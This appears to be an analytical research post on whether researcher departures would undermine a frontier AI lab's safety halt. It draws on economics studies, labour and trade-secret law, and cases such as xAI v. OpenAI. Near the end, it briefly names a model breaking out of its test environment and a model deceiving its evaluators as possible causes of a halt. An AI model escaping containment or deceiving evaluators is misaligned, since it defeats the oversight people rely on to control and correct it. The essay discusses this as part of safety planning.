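During the halt, safety-minded recruits might be more useful than the training specialists they replaced, because a lab that has stopped until its safeguards are ready can resume sooner if more people work on them. Once the safeguards were ready, the lab would need training specialists again. How much the turnover set it back would depend on whether it could rehire specialists or had kept enough of them to teach others.

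But some of the people who run training also worry about it. Coxon worked on pre-training. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pre-training at Anthropic, signed the July letter and wrote that it seemed prudent to have the ability to slow down deliberately. At least five OpenAI signers had job titles that mentioned pre-training. One of them, David Clyde, wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon. If people like these stayed through a halt, a lab could keep staff who knew how to restart training. Clyde wanted a negotiated slowdown, however, and he might feel differently if OpenAI stopped alone.

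Marks wrote that the more senior an employee is, the more concerned they are, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Thinking Machines all signed the letter. This evidence weakens the worry in *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* that high-status capabilities researchers would rally their colleagues against a halt. However, senior signers also help decide whether their labs halt, and their public concern had not led them to stop all frontier training.

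### How departures change a lab

Departures will also shift the average views of a lab's staff if the people who leave have different views from those who stay, even if nobody changes their mind, an effect economists call sorting.

Suppose a lab has 100 capabilities researchers, 30 of whom would support a halt. If the lab keeps training, 20% of the supporters and 10% of the others leave within a year. If it halts, 10% of the supporters and 30% of the others leave. These rates are invented to illustrate how a halt could change the mix of researchers who stay.

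| | Supporters left | Others left | Total left | Supporters as share of remaining staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | – | – | – | 30% |
| Lab keeps training | 6 | 7 | 13 | 28% |
| Lab halts | 3 | 21 | 24 | 36% |

The lab loses 24 researchers if it halts, compared with 13 if it carries on. The halt keeps three supporters who would otherwise have left, but 14 more of the other researchers leave. To make up the difference, the lab would need to recruit 11 people who could do the work and would not otherwise have come.

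Over time, hiring would widen the gap between a lab that halted and one that never slowed down, because the halted lab would attract mostly people who approved of the halt, while the other would attract more people who wanted speed. The July signatures are consistent with this sorting. By the evening of launch day, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division, according to rough figures quoted by thezvi that used headcounts from LinkedIn. But the signatures may also reflect whom the organisers knew.

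A halt might also separate staff by motive. Amodei has reportedly worried that newcomers might come to Anthropic for the money. If a halt lowered the share price, people who came for the money would have more reason to leave than those who came for the mission, and the staff who remained might be more willing to accept a second halt. But researchers who came for the mission may, like Coxon, leave at once if the lab seems to abandon it, even as colleagues who came for the money wait for their shares to vest.

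Companies can also change the mix of views without anyone resigning. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how Meta, Google and Twitter hired idealistic people to build safeguards, supported them for a while, then gradually cut their funding. After some of these employees spoke out, the companies broke up their teams and declared the work everyone's responsibility. OpenAI did much the same with the Superalignment team, though only after both of the team's leaders had left. Infobae notes that placing safety staff inside research teams can build in controls from the start, but can also make it harder for them to question the pace.

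The mix of views matters because staff influence what a lab does. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also said they helped move OpenAI from resisting state regulation to supporting some of it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's policy depended mainly on how fast its technology was advancing. Even if staff have only part of the influence they claim, a lab that lost its most cautious people would face less pressure to slow down.

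A resignation can also make the remaining staff more outspoken. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios. One Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public", and other researchers, including Hubinger, then described their own fears. Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published his essay calling for slower development. Coxon may have hastened the essay, but he cannot be its only cause, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for voluntary slowdowns two days before the resignation.

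Departures from a halted lab would change the balance of opinion at the labs those researchers join. If 15 of the 21 opponents who left the halted lab joined a rival of the same size and original makeup, supporters of a halt would fall from 30% to 26% of the rival's researchers. A halt would then be harder to achieve at the rival, while another would be easier at the halted lab. This could make a unilateral halt less likely to lead to a coordinated one, which would need the rival's agreement.

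## What a lab loses when researchers go

Even if a halt drove away more researchers than it kept or attracted, the loss would matter to the argument only if it damaged the lab beyond the delay. When a researcher leaves, the lab loses the work they would have done. Colleagues may also become less productive without someone they were used to working with, and good people may be less willing to join a lab that its best researchers have left. Economists have measured losses like these in universities and companies, but there appears to be no comparable study of frontier AI labs.

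### People compared with buildings

Comparing labs that lost people with labs that kept them would be misleading, because researchers often leave organisations that are already in trouble. Google, for example, had fallen behind before its best-known departures of 2026. Economists avoid this problem by studying losses of staff that had nothing to do with how well the organisation was doing.

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, and Allied bombs later destroyed university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) used both events to compare the value of people with that of buildings and equipment. Losing 10% of human capital (the scientists and their skills) reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a department from the middle to about the 42nd percentile if departments' output followed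 a bell curve. This reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that reduction did not persist.

The gap between the effects of losing people and losing equipment could be smaller in AI, because a frontier lab depends on its chips far more than most science departments of the 1930s depended on their buildings. A rich company can probably also replace people faster than a university under a dictatorship could.

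### Colleagues who lose a collaborator

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied American inventors whose co-inventor had died at 60 or younger. They matched each of 4,714 inventors who died with a living one of the same age and with the same number of patent applications, and compared the two inventors' collaborators. Eight years after the death, the dead inventors' collaborators were earning about $7,000 a year (4%) less than the living inventors' collaborators. Their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15% lower.

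Other inventors at the same company patented slightly more after the death, perhaps because it opened up promotions and resources. Most of the damage came from the loss of close partnerships, which had become more valuable as two people learned to work together. A lab that replaced a departed researcher with an equally able stranger would therefore not recover the partnership's value right away.

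Suppose a team has ten equally productive researchers, and one who works closely with three of the others leaves. If those three each become 15% less productive, the team loses the output of 1.45 researchers (1 + 3 × 0.15) instead of 1. That estimate would be too low for a senior researcher and too high for a junior one. Jaravel and colleagues found that after a collaborator died, inventors lost the most income when the collaborator had earned as much as they did or more. They found no clear loss when the collaborator came from a lower earnings group.

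*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) found a smaller effect among American medical researchers. After 112 eminent life scientists died suddenly, their co-authors' publications, adjusted for quality, fell by a lasting 5% to 8%. Here, how closely they had collaborated made little difference. Co-authors working on the most similar topics lost the most, which suggests that losing the star's ideas hurt them more than losing a familiar way of working. If AI labs are similar, losing a leading pre-training researcher could hurt the work of several others in pre-training, including some who rarely worked with that person.

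Losing a collaborator doesn't always hurt the employer's remaining staff. *Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2022), a German study of 845 unexpected deaths of inventors, found that collaborators' output fell moderately overall, but did not fall among those who worked for the same employer as the inventor who died. These colleagues were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. Poege and colleagues argue that an employer who urgently needs to fill a gap depends more on the people who remain, and so offers them better conditions and more resources.

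Jaravel and colleagues found losses of similar size whether or not the collaborators worked for the same employer, and it is unclear why the two studies disagree. If the German result applies to AI labs, a lab could make up for some of the loss by giving the remaining researchers more senior roles and more computing power. A halt would free chips, making the extra computing power easier to provide.

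Deaths are also an imperfect guide to resignations. Poege and colleagues point out that coworkers often keep exchanging ideas after one of them changes employer, although confidentiality rules would limit this between rival AI labs. The studies may therefore overstate how much a single resignation hurts the people left behind. But a resignation can also persuade others to leave, whereas the German deaths made coworkers more likely to stay.

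### Stars who change employers

*The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 leading stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Analysts' performance fell by about 20% on average when they changed banks. The groups they joined also performed worse, and the hiring bank's market value fell.

*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) found that analysts who changed firms performed worse, on average, for at least five years. The decline lasted only two years for those who moved between equally capable firms, and those who joined a stronger firm or brought teammates had no significant decline.

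Some of the fall in star analysts' performance after a move may reflect earlier good luck, since analysts tend to become stars after good years. But luck does not easily explain why those who moved with teammates kept up their performance. The fall more likely happens because part of a star's success comes from colleagues and the employer's resources.

When a star researcher leaves alone, the lab keeps its code, data, chips and the rest of the team, which should help a successor do well. A group departure is worse because the team's way of working goes with it. Baghai, Silva and Ye, in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, found that inventors who depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt, but that team members who moved to a new firm together became more productive.

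A lab might also try to replace its losses by hiring from rivals. If AI research resembles stock analysis, a researcher who arrives alone from an equally strong lab might need up to two years to work as well as before. But analysts write forecasts for investors, and much of their work depends on relationships with clients, so the time could be quite different in AI.

### Future recruits

A department that loses its best scientists may struggle to attract others of the same standard. This could help explain why the losses in Germany lasted so much longer than the bomb damage, since money and materials are enough to replace a building but good scientists also have to want to come. An AI lab that lost its best researchers could have similar trouble recruiting after a halt, especially if it had gone a year or more without frontier work to offer.

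Departures can also make room for newcomers. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) studied the fields of 452 life scientists who died early. The scientists' collaborators published far less in those fields afterwards, while articles by other scientists rose by 8.6% on average. These additional articles were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and more often came from scientists new to the field. A lab that lost a dominant researcher might benefit from people with different ideas, but only if it already employed them or could hire them.

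### Apple

Apple lost a larger share of its model-building staff than any frontier lab is known to have lost during the pauses of 2026. The dozen or so departures that Segye Ilbo counted in 2025 were from Apple's whole AI organisation, so they don't show that the core foundation-model team of 50 to 60 people lost a fifth of its members.

Eight named people left Apple's core team between July 2025 and January 2026: its leader Ruoming Pang, three colleagues who followed him to Meta, and four researchers listed in *Apple loses several AI researchers, top Siri executive amid talent exodus* (Gurman, 2026). The team lost 13% to 16% of its members in about seven months, nearly the share OpenAI would ordinarily lose in a year.

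Apple's AI products struggled in the same period. Apple repeatedly delayed the new version of Siri, its voice assistant, and turned to Google for help with the underlying models. But the departures did not necessarily cause this. According to Gurman, many people left because Apple had decided to outsource some of the technology. For the model team, that decision was a little like a halt, because Apple no longer relied on their work for its best model. It may have been harder to accept than a halt for safety, because Apple was buying from a rival and did not say when it would stop.

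The team continued after Pang left. Apple promoted Zhifeng Chen from within to replace him, and put several managers between Chen and the researchers, who had mostly reported directly to Pang. In June 2026 Apple announced a new generation of its foundation models. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said Apple used none of the Gemini models that Google deploys, according to MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). But Google had been helping Apple build its core models, so the announcement does not show how much the remaining team could have done alone.

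### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's experience counts against the idea that losing famous researchers cripples a lab. It lost Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike and Mira Murati in 2024 but still released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Both set records on an index of AI capabilities, according to the research group Epoch AI in "AI capabilities progress has sped up" and "GPT-6 Astra" (September 2026).

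However, OpenAI was hiring several people for every one it lost, and it never stopped training for long. A halted lab would probably hire far fewer capabilities researchers. Capability scores also wouldn't reflect any damage to safety research, such as the break-up of the Superalignment team. No one can know whether OpenAI's models would have been better if more researchers had stayed.

Meta's experience shows how hard it is to buy a replacement team. It began recruiting for its superintelligence group in June 2025, and Axios reported the group's first model, Muse Spark, in "Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang" (April 2026). That was quick for a new group, and Meta has released several models since. But despite Meta's spending, models from Anthropic and OpenAI led the comparison in "Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3" (September 2026).

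Some of Meta's recruits left before the new team could have learned to work well together. Axios points out that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle other employees. New stars can also take resources from existing staff, according to Fabrizio Ferraro and Matteo Prato's research on financial analysts, summarised by IESE Insight. Meta was also trying to catch up with labs that had started earlier, so its case does not show how much harm these problems did.

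### During a halt and after it

A lab that has halted frontier training does not immediately need a full training team. Losing pre-training specialists would hurt it immediately only if it had planned to give them other work, as Anthropic did when it moved people to safety and security. Otherwise, most of the harm would come when the lab resumed training.

A lab could use the halt to rebuild its team. If rebuilding takes longer than the time left in the halt, the departures delay the lab further by the difference. For example, if a lab halts for 12 months and needs nine months to find replacements and get them working together, losing researchers six months into the halt would add three months of delay.

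| When the researchers leave | Time left in the halt | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 month | 11 months | None |
| After 8 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| When training resumes | None | 9 months |

Early departures are therefore easier for the lab to absorb. But researchers who can keep an outside offer open have good reason to wait to see whether training resumes, so many might leave late. The calculation also assumes that replacements could learn the job during the halt. They could study the code and run small experiments, but not practise the largest runs until training resumed.

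The full loss may take longer to appear. MIT News, describing an early version of the study of eminent life scientists, reported that a scientist's death did not harm collaborations already under way, and that the losses appeared several years later. A lab might likewise complete a model that its former staff had planned, then have more trouble with the next one. AI models follow each other much faster than medical discoveries do, though, so any such delay would probably be shorter.

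### If AI does more of the research

AI systems may be able to replace some of what departing researchers did. Anthropic said in "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise the work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI claimed in "Research acceleration" (September 2026) that it had built an automated research intern that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI" (September 2026). All these figures come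 from companies with an interest in showing rapid progress. "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes a small independent test in which agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

If this pattern holds, a lab could replace a departing engineer's coding more easily than a senior researcher's judgement about which experiments to run. A halt could also restrict the AI systems meant to fill the gaps. OpenAI's September pause covered internal use of its most capable models as well as their training, so a lab that did the same would lose its best agents while it was losing staff.

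## What departing researchers carry to rival labs

The fifth premise is that researchers who left a halted lab would speed up its rivals and so defeat part of the halt's safety purpose. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* treats this as probable but does not estimate the size of the effect, which depends on what the researchers know, whether a rival may lawfully use it, and how soon the rival would have learned it anyway.

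### What a researcher takes

A researcher who changes labs takes general skills with her, such as writing code that runs efficiently on thousands of chips. She also takes tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how gained from experience. Someone who has watched many large training runs may notice early that one is going wrong without being able to explain how she knows. Her new colleagues can learn this only slowly, by working beside her.

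Other knowledge is much quicker to pass on. Suppose a lab spent three months finding out that a promising mixture of training data did not help. A former employee could save a rival most of that time in one conversation. She could also describe her old lab's unpublished methods that worked. She might even take copies of files, such as source code or a model's weights (its trained parameters).

| What she takes | Example | May a rival use it? | How else a rival could get it |
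|---|---|---|---|
| General skill | Writing code for thousands of chips | Yes | Hiring or training other people |
| Tacit knowledge | Sensing that a run is going wrong | Usually, because it is hard to separate from skill | Practice on its own large runs |
| Knowledge of failures | Which data mixtures did not help | Often not, if the old lab kept it secret | Repeating the experiments |
| Unpublished methods | The recipe for a stage of training | Not from her, if the recipe is secret | Finding it independently, or studying released models |
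| Files | Source code, model weights | No, and taking them can be a crime | Only if the lab releases them |

### Know-how that spreads without anyone leaving

Rival labs learn a lot about each other even when nobody changes jobs. Labs publish some of their research, and Axios points out that they also invest in one another, buy one another's services and use the same cloud providers. Confidentiality agreements limit what a supplier may pass on, but its engineers still use what they learn from one customer's problems to solve another's.

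Rival labs can also gain know-how from released models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. This can transfer abilities without revealing how the original developer produced them. According to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, Elon Musk testified in his 2026 case against Sam Altman that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. The firm adds that in April the White House accused China of distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale.

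Industrial secrets leaked fairly quickly even before the internet. Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American companies for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) and found that rivals typically knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new one worked within about a year of its development. The information spread through employees who changed jobs, but also through suppliers, customers and professional meetings. If AI secrets leak at a similar speed, a researcher who takes a lab's newest method to a rival advances the rival by months, since it would have learned the method within about a year anyway.

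A lab that halted frontier training would have no stronger models to release for rivals to distil, and less new work to publish. What it had already learned about the next generation would then reach rivals mainly through people, so a departing researcher who knew its plans would matter more than usual.

### Non-competes and garden leave

A non-compete is a contract term that bars someone from working for a rival for a time. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, treats nearly all of them as void. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids contracts that stop people from practising a lawful trade, and since 2024 state law has applied this rule wherever the employee signed the contract. An OpenAI researcher can therefore resign and join Anthropic immediately.

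Elsewhere in the United States, the rules on noncompete agreements vary by state. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a national ban in 2024, but a Texas court blocked it and the commission stopped defending it in September 2025.

California has made leaving easier still by banning "stay-or-pay" clauses, which make employees repay money if they leave. The ban covers contracts signed since 1 January 2026, with some exceptions (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026, *Trade Secrets 2026*).

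British courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. Employers in Britain can also use garden leave, a paid notice period during which the leaver is still employed but may not start elsewhere. A non-compete applies after the job ends and need not be paid. Nolan calls the reported terms at London-based Google DeepMind non-competes, but they also resemble garden leave because the researchers stay on full pay.

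Britain may restrict non-compete clauses. In 2023 the government proposed limiting them to three months, while leaving paid notice and garden leave unchanged. In November 2025 its successor consulted on several options, including a ban.

A DeepMind researcher whose terms prevent them from starting at a rival for six months brings older knowledge when they arrive. If DeepMind halted frontier training, its departing researchers would therefore probably help rivals later and less than those leaving a Californian lab.

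### Trade secrets and inevitable disclosure

A researcher who is free to join a rival must still keep her old employer's secrets. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. This can include knowledge of what failed, since a rival could use it to avoid repeating the failures. A rival may still use a method that it develops independently or learns by studying a product it obtained lawfully.

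Some courts have held that a person may be unable to do a new job without using a former employer's secrets, a theory known as inevitable disclosure. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a similar job at Quaker for several months, though he had not signed a non-compete. A California appeals court rejected the theory in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) because it would impose a non-compete the employee never agreed to.

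The federal statute also bars a judge from stopping someone from taking a job. A judge may set conditions on the job only where there is evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because of what the person knows. A California lab that halted frontier training therefore could not keep its pre-training specialists from joining a rival by arguing that they knew too much.

Suing the rival is also hard. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret lawyer, says in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit* that the old employer must show that the new one actually received and used the secret. In her view, suspicious timing, aggressive recruiting and even downloaded files are not enough. Proving use would be one of the hardest problems in an AI case, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. A stolen training method may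 leave no recognisable trace in the finished model, which consists of billions of numbers.

### xAI against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

Musk's company xAI has filed two lawsuits over what departing researchers take to rivals. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. xAI alleged that he had sold about $7 million of xAI shares, resigned three days later and taken secrets about its chatbot Grok to bring to OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's claim that Li admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present. Li has denied wrongdoing, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*.

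Judge Rita Lin issued an emergency order five days after xAI sued. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's files. Until xAI confirmed the deletion, he could not work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff. The order was due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless the court or the parties extended it. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that he also faced a criminal investigation.

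While it lasted, the order worked like a non-compete for one person, even in California. But xAI obtained it with evidence about files and a confidentiality agreement Li had signed. A lab whose departing researchers had copied nothing could not expect a similar order.

xAI's case against OpenAI failed. Filed in September 2025, it accused OpenAI of recruiting xAI's engineers to obtain source code and other secrets. Lin dismissed it in February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise it, according to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026). She found that xAI had shown no misconduct by OpenAI and had merely pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time.

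On 15 June she dismissed the revised case and did not allow xAI to try again. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She considered it routine to ask a candidate about earlier projects, and wrote that employers could otherwise face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

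The ruling did not decide whether Li took anything. It suggests that a rival could hire several people from a halted lab at once and ask about their experience without much legal risk, as long as it did not encourage them to bring secrets.

### Apple against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, along with OpenAI's hardware company io Products and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. The dispute concerns consumer devices, not model training. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) summarises Apple's allegations that the two men used its confidential information to help OpenAI develop hardware, got more inside knowledge from Apple staff in job interviews, and taught new recruits how to avoid scrutiny when they left. OpenAI denies this and says Apple is presenting ordinary interviews as theft.

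No court has decided whether the allegations are true. On 13 October Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI and the other defendants to respond quickly to some of Apple's requests for records. The next day he said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple on an injunction, and OpenAI promised not to use the disputed information while the case continued. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*, the judge can enforce the promise, and OpenAI must make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices.

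OpenAI brought its own claims against Apple on 27 November, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI Sues Apple Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft in California*. OpenAI alleges that someone who left Apple for OpenAI, stayed six months and then returned to Apple took confidential plans for an OpenAI device. It had earlier said the person took more than a hundred files. Apple had said in October that it found nothing to support the accusation.

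More than 400 people have moved from Apple to OpenAI, but Apple, which is suing, does not claim that most of them carried secrets. Its lawyer told the judge that only "a few bad apples" were at fault. However, if Apple's allegations about interviews are true, a rival could learn something from a halted lab's researchers by interviewing them, even without hiring them.

### The criminal case against Linwei Ding

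Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, is the clearest case of someone taking AI files. Between 2022 and 2023 he moved confidential documents about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages at trial, while Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) gives a total of about 14,000, 105 of which contained trade secrets.

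While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes one of the company's documents, which mentioned Google's platform and said that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". His defence argued that many Google employees and contractors could see the Google documents, and that nobody had shown that he used them commercially.

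In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026) because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

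Prosecution may deter researchers from copying files, but it came too late to keep this know-how from leaving Google. More than four years passed between the first upload and the sentence. Even xAI's failed case against OpenAI took about nine months. If the halted lab's lead is only six months, most legal remedies would come after a rival had caught up, though a court can issue an emergency order like the one against Li within days.

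### What patents show about job moves

Economists can use patent citations to trace some of the knowledge that moves between companies. In *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal counted how often companies cited an inventor's earlier patents before and after hiring that inventor. They compared these counts with citations to similar patents whose inventors had not moved. Hiring an inventor raised a company's citations to that person's earlier patents by about 219%.

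Almost half of the increase came from the recruits building on their own earlier work, and that share shrank surprisingly slowly. Evidently, their new colleagues did not learn everything the recruits knew and then carry on without them. If AI research is similar, a rival that hired a pre-training specialist from a halted lab would gain most in the projects she worked on herself.

Patents are public, however, so the hiring companies could have read them without hiring anyone. Recruits from a halted lab might make a larger difference because a rival cannot read the lab's unpublished methods, though trade-secret law could reduce that difference. Citation counts also do not measure how much time the hiring company saved, which is what matters for a halt.

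The gain also depends on who hires them. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, studied engineers who moved from American companies to foreign ones. Companies learned more from a hire when the engineer's expertise differed from what they already knew, and when they were less committed to their own established technology. This suggests that a halted lab's specialists would help a company that had fallen behind more than they would help another leading lab. The leading lab could still reach a dangerous capability first, but more companies might follow it sooner.

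In 1985 Michigan replaced its antitrust statutes and, apparently by accident, repealed its ban on non-competes. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patents to track inventors' moves between employers. After the repeal, inventors in Michigan became about 8% less likely to change employers, compared with inventors in states that still did not enforce non-competes.

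The effect was larger for inventors whose skills were specific to their company or who specialised in a narrow field, as many pre-training researchers do. But an 8% reduction is small compared with the departures a halt might cause. If 25 capabilities researchers would otherwise leave, it would keep only two of them. The Michigan figure covers all inventors, including those who had never signed a non-compete, so strict terms for everyone at one lab could have a stronger effect.

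### How a six-month lead could shrink

Suppose a lab is six months ahead of its nearest rival and is about to train a model with a dangerous capability. If it carries on, the model will exist almost at once. If it halts, the first such model will appear when the lab resumes training or the rival catches up, whichever comes first.

The halt can therefore delay the dangerous model by at most six months. If leavers save the rival one month, the limit falls to five. The delay is the length of the halt or the lab's lead minus the time leavers save the rival, whichever is shorter.

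| Length of halt | Delay if leavers save the rival nothing | Delay if they save it one month | Delay if they save it three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 5 months | 3 months |

A two-month halt keeps its full benefit in every column because the rival is still behind when the lab resumes. But while the lab would still be four months ahead if nobody had helped the rival, it would be only one month ahead if departing researchers had saved the rival three months. That would leave the lab little room to halt again.

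Departing researchers would cancel the whole delay from a halt only if they saved a rival as much time as the lab's lead. They would need to save it six months if the lead were six months, but only two if the lead were two. A rival only two months behind would have less to learn from them, though. If the lab had no lead, halting alone would cause no delay even if every researcher stayed.

Recruits are much more likely to save a rival one month than three. A rival that worked 20% faster would do six months of work in five, but to finish in three it would have to double its pace. A few recruits would hardly double the pace of a lab with hundreds of researchers unless they could solve the one problem holding it up. They would help even less if the rival was mainly short of chips.

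Recruits also take time to become useful. If they need two months to resign, move and learn the rival's code, the rival does the first two months of work without them. Working 20% faster with their help, it would finish the remaining four months of work in about 3.3 months, so the saving falls to roughly 20 days. Researchers whose contracts kept them away for six months would arrive after the rival had caught up.

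Only the help that rivals get from excess attrition counts against the halt, since some researchers would have joined them anyway.

### Safety methods and ageing knowledge

Departing researchers can also make a rival safer. Dario Amodei and Jan Leike, who had both helped develop training on human feedback, took that experience from OpenAI to Anthropic. But the method also made chatbots easier to sell, so a rival that gains a safety method may advance faster as well as become safer.

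Most people who left because of a halt would disagree with it, so they would be unlikely to make a rival more cautious. Safety researchers may also have to keep their methods secret. The disputed dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned what safety staff had shared with outsiders. A halted lab that wanted its rivals to be safer could publish its safety methods, making them available to every rival without anyone having to leave.

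Information can also flow back to the lab that researchers leave. Rafael Corredoira and Lori Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, found that semiconductor companies became more likely to cite a rival's patents after losing employees to it, presumably because former colleagues stayed in touch. A halted lab might similarly hear more about its rivals' work, though confidentiality rules should limit the details.

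A departing researcher's knowledge also loses value with time, though there is no good estimate of how fast in AI. After a lab stops its largest experiments, its researchers learn little more about frontier training, while rivals keep learning. Someone who leaves in the first month knows methods that a rival may not have found yet. If she leaves after a year, a rival that was six months behind has probably caught up, and much of what she knows about training is no longer new to it, though she would still bring her general skill and judgement.

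The researchers who leave first are the most useful to rivals because their knowledge is the most current. If most researchers wait to see whether the halt ends, they will take older knowledge with them when they leave.

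## How a lab could keep its researchers through a halt

The sixth premise is that a lab could not keep its researchers from leaving at a cost it could bear. Researchers leave for pay, frontier work or influence, or because they fear their skills will become outdated, so no single remedy would suit everyone. A lab can address most of these motives on its own, but rival labs will still offer frontier jobs unless they halt too.

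### Early notice and a second role

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* recommends warning staff long before a halt. A lab could run an internal prediction market, in which employees bet on whether it will pause within a given period, and notify everyone if a pause looks likely within a year. The warning would soften the shock and give people time to plan. It would cost very little, but it would give staff a year to collect offers from rivals. That may be tolerable, because a lab can replace people who leave early more easily than those who leave just before training resumes.

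Giving staff early notice is harder for a company with publicly traded shares. A strong internal signal that training will stop would probably count as inside information, so employees who knew of it could not lawfully sell their shares until the company announced it. The lab would have to warn investors at the same time as its staff, or ask staff to hold shares they expected to fall.

In the comments, the post's author suggested giving every employee a "pause role", a project or team to join if the lab halts. This addresses the fear of being idle or losing one's job. But, as the author acknowledged, the useful work depends on what caused the halt. The lab would need security engineers if a model had broken out of its test environment, or interpretability research if a model had deceived its evaluators. A lab could prepare a plan for each of the most likely causes, but employees would treat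 the roles as a formality unless they sometimes practised them.

### Moving capabilities researchers to safety work

Anthropic moved more than 100 people to safety and security work in 2026, but that was for a delay of only weeks. In a longer halt, researchers would stay in such jobs only if they felt useful, and people disagree about how quickly they could become useful.

Commenters on the forum post were fairly optimistic. One thought that good researchers probably already have ideas for safety projects that they have not prioritized. Another argued that a lab should be ready to move everyone to safety work so that it could end the pause sooner. This would give people who want to train larger models a reason to do the work, since finishing it would let them return to their old jobs. They also know how the lab trained its models, which outside safety researchers usually do not.

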